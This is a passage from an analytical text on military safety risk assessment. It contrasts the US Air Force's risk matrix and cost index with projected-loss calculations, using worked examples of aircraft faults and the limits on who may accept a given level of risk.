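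The US Air Force combines a matrix with a measure of value for money when it ranks projects to remove workplace hazards. In its mishap prevention instruction, the Department of the Air Force (2020) gives each hazard a code from 1 (critical) to 5 (negligible). It then calculates a cost index for each project:

index = project cost / (hazard multiplier × average number of people exposed each day)

The multiplier rises with severity and probability, from 0.26 to 188. A $2,100 project that protects 25 people from a hazard with a multiplier of 21 has an index of 2,100 / (21 × 25) = 4. A lower index means better value.

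The index affects priority only among projects with the same code. In the sample list, a code 1 project with an index of 113 comes before a code 2 project with an index of 4, even though the code 2 project is 28 times better value by the Air Force's own measure. Giving absolute priority to critical dangers may be deliberate, but it can be expensive. The formula also leaves out how much of the hazard a project would remove, so two safeguards against the same hazard that cost the same would have the same index even if one reduced the hazard by 10 percent and the other by 90 percent.

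### Projected losses in the US Air Force

The US Air Force's calculation of projected aircraft losses, described earlier, comes closer to expected loss. It multiplies flying hours by the accident rate and the cost of each accident. A constant accident rate suits bird strikes and lightning, but the Air Force warns against assuming one for parts that wear out.

This calculation includes something that the matrix leaves out, which is how long the aircraft will be exposed to the hazard. Consider two faults, each of which would destroy a $50 million aircraft:

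- A test aircraft has a fault with a probability of one in 100,000 per flying hour and will fly 100 hours. The rating is High, and the projected loss is 0.001 × $50 million = $50,000.
- An operational fleet has a fault with a probability of eight in ten million per flying hour and flies 100,000 hours a year. The rating is Medium, and the projected loss is 0.08 × $50 million = $4 million a year.

The Medium risk has 80 times as much expected loss in one year as the High risk has in the whole test programme. Narrower bands or better colours would not correct this, because the matrix rates risk per flying hour.

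Under the Department of the Air Force's mishap prevention instruction, amended in April 2024, the risk level may determine who makes a decision, but the decision itself must be based on projected losses. The Department now prefers to use limits on projected annual losses to choose the decision maker as well. In its example, a wing commander could accept up to $100 million a year, the head of a major command up to $1 billion, and only the Secretary of the Air Force could accept more. The Department acknowledges that many programmes, following MIL-STD-882E, still use the risk level without considering exposure.

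An assessment must state the projected losses for each year and for the whole period of exposure. It must also describe the available safeguards, how far each would reduce those losses, and what each would cost. This gives the decision maker figures that a ranked list of hazards lacks. The decision maker must have the authority to pay for a safeguard as well as to accept the risk.

The matrix still affects which risks get this treatment. Since only High and Serious risks need a full written assessment, the fleet's $4 million fault could go without one. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) also defines a high risk by its position in the matrix. In April 2024, a memorandum added to it replaced several rounds of senior approval during testing with a single acceptance of the design's high risks before the first flight. For the largest programmes, a senior official then reviews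 those risks at least once a year. One early decision can therefore cover a long test campaign, so it is more important to estimate exposure correctly.

Projected losses do not settle Wall's question about preferences. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing $5 billion has a projected loss of $50 million a year, so a wing commander could accept the risk under the example limits, but the Secretary might reasonably want to make that decision personally. The Department generally has assessors state the number and cost of equipment losses and the number of injuries and deaths. They may combine these into one dollar figure, using a standard value for each death, or use another valuation if it describes the consequences more accurately and they explain why. An assessor who thought a very large loss deserved extra weight could propose a valuation that includes it, and the decision-maker would see both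 the weight and the reason for it.
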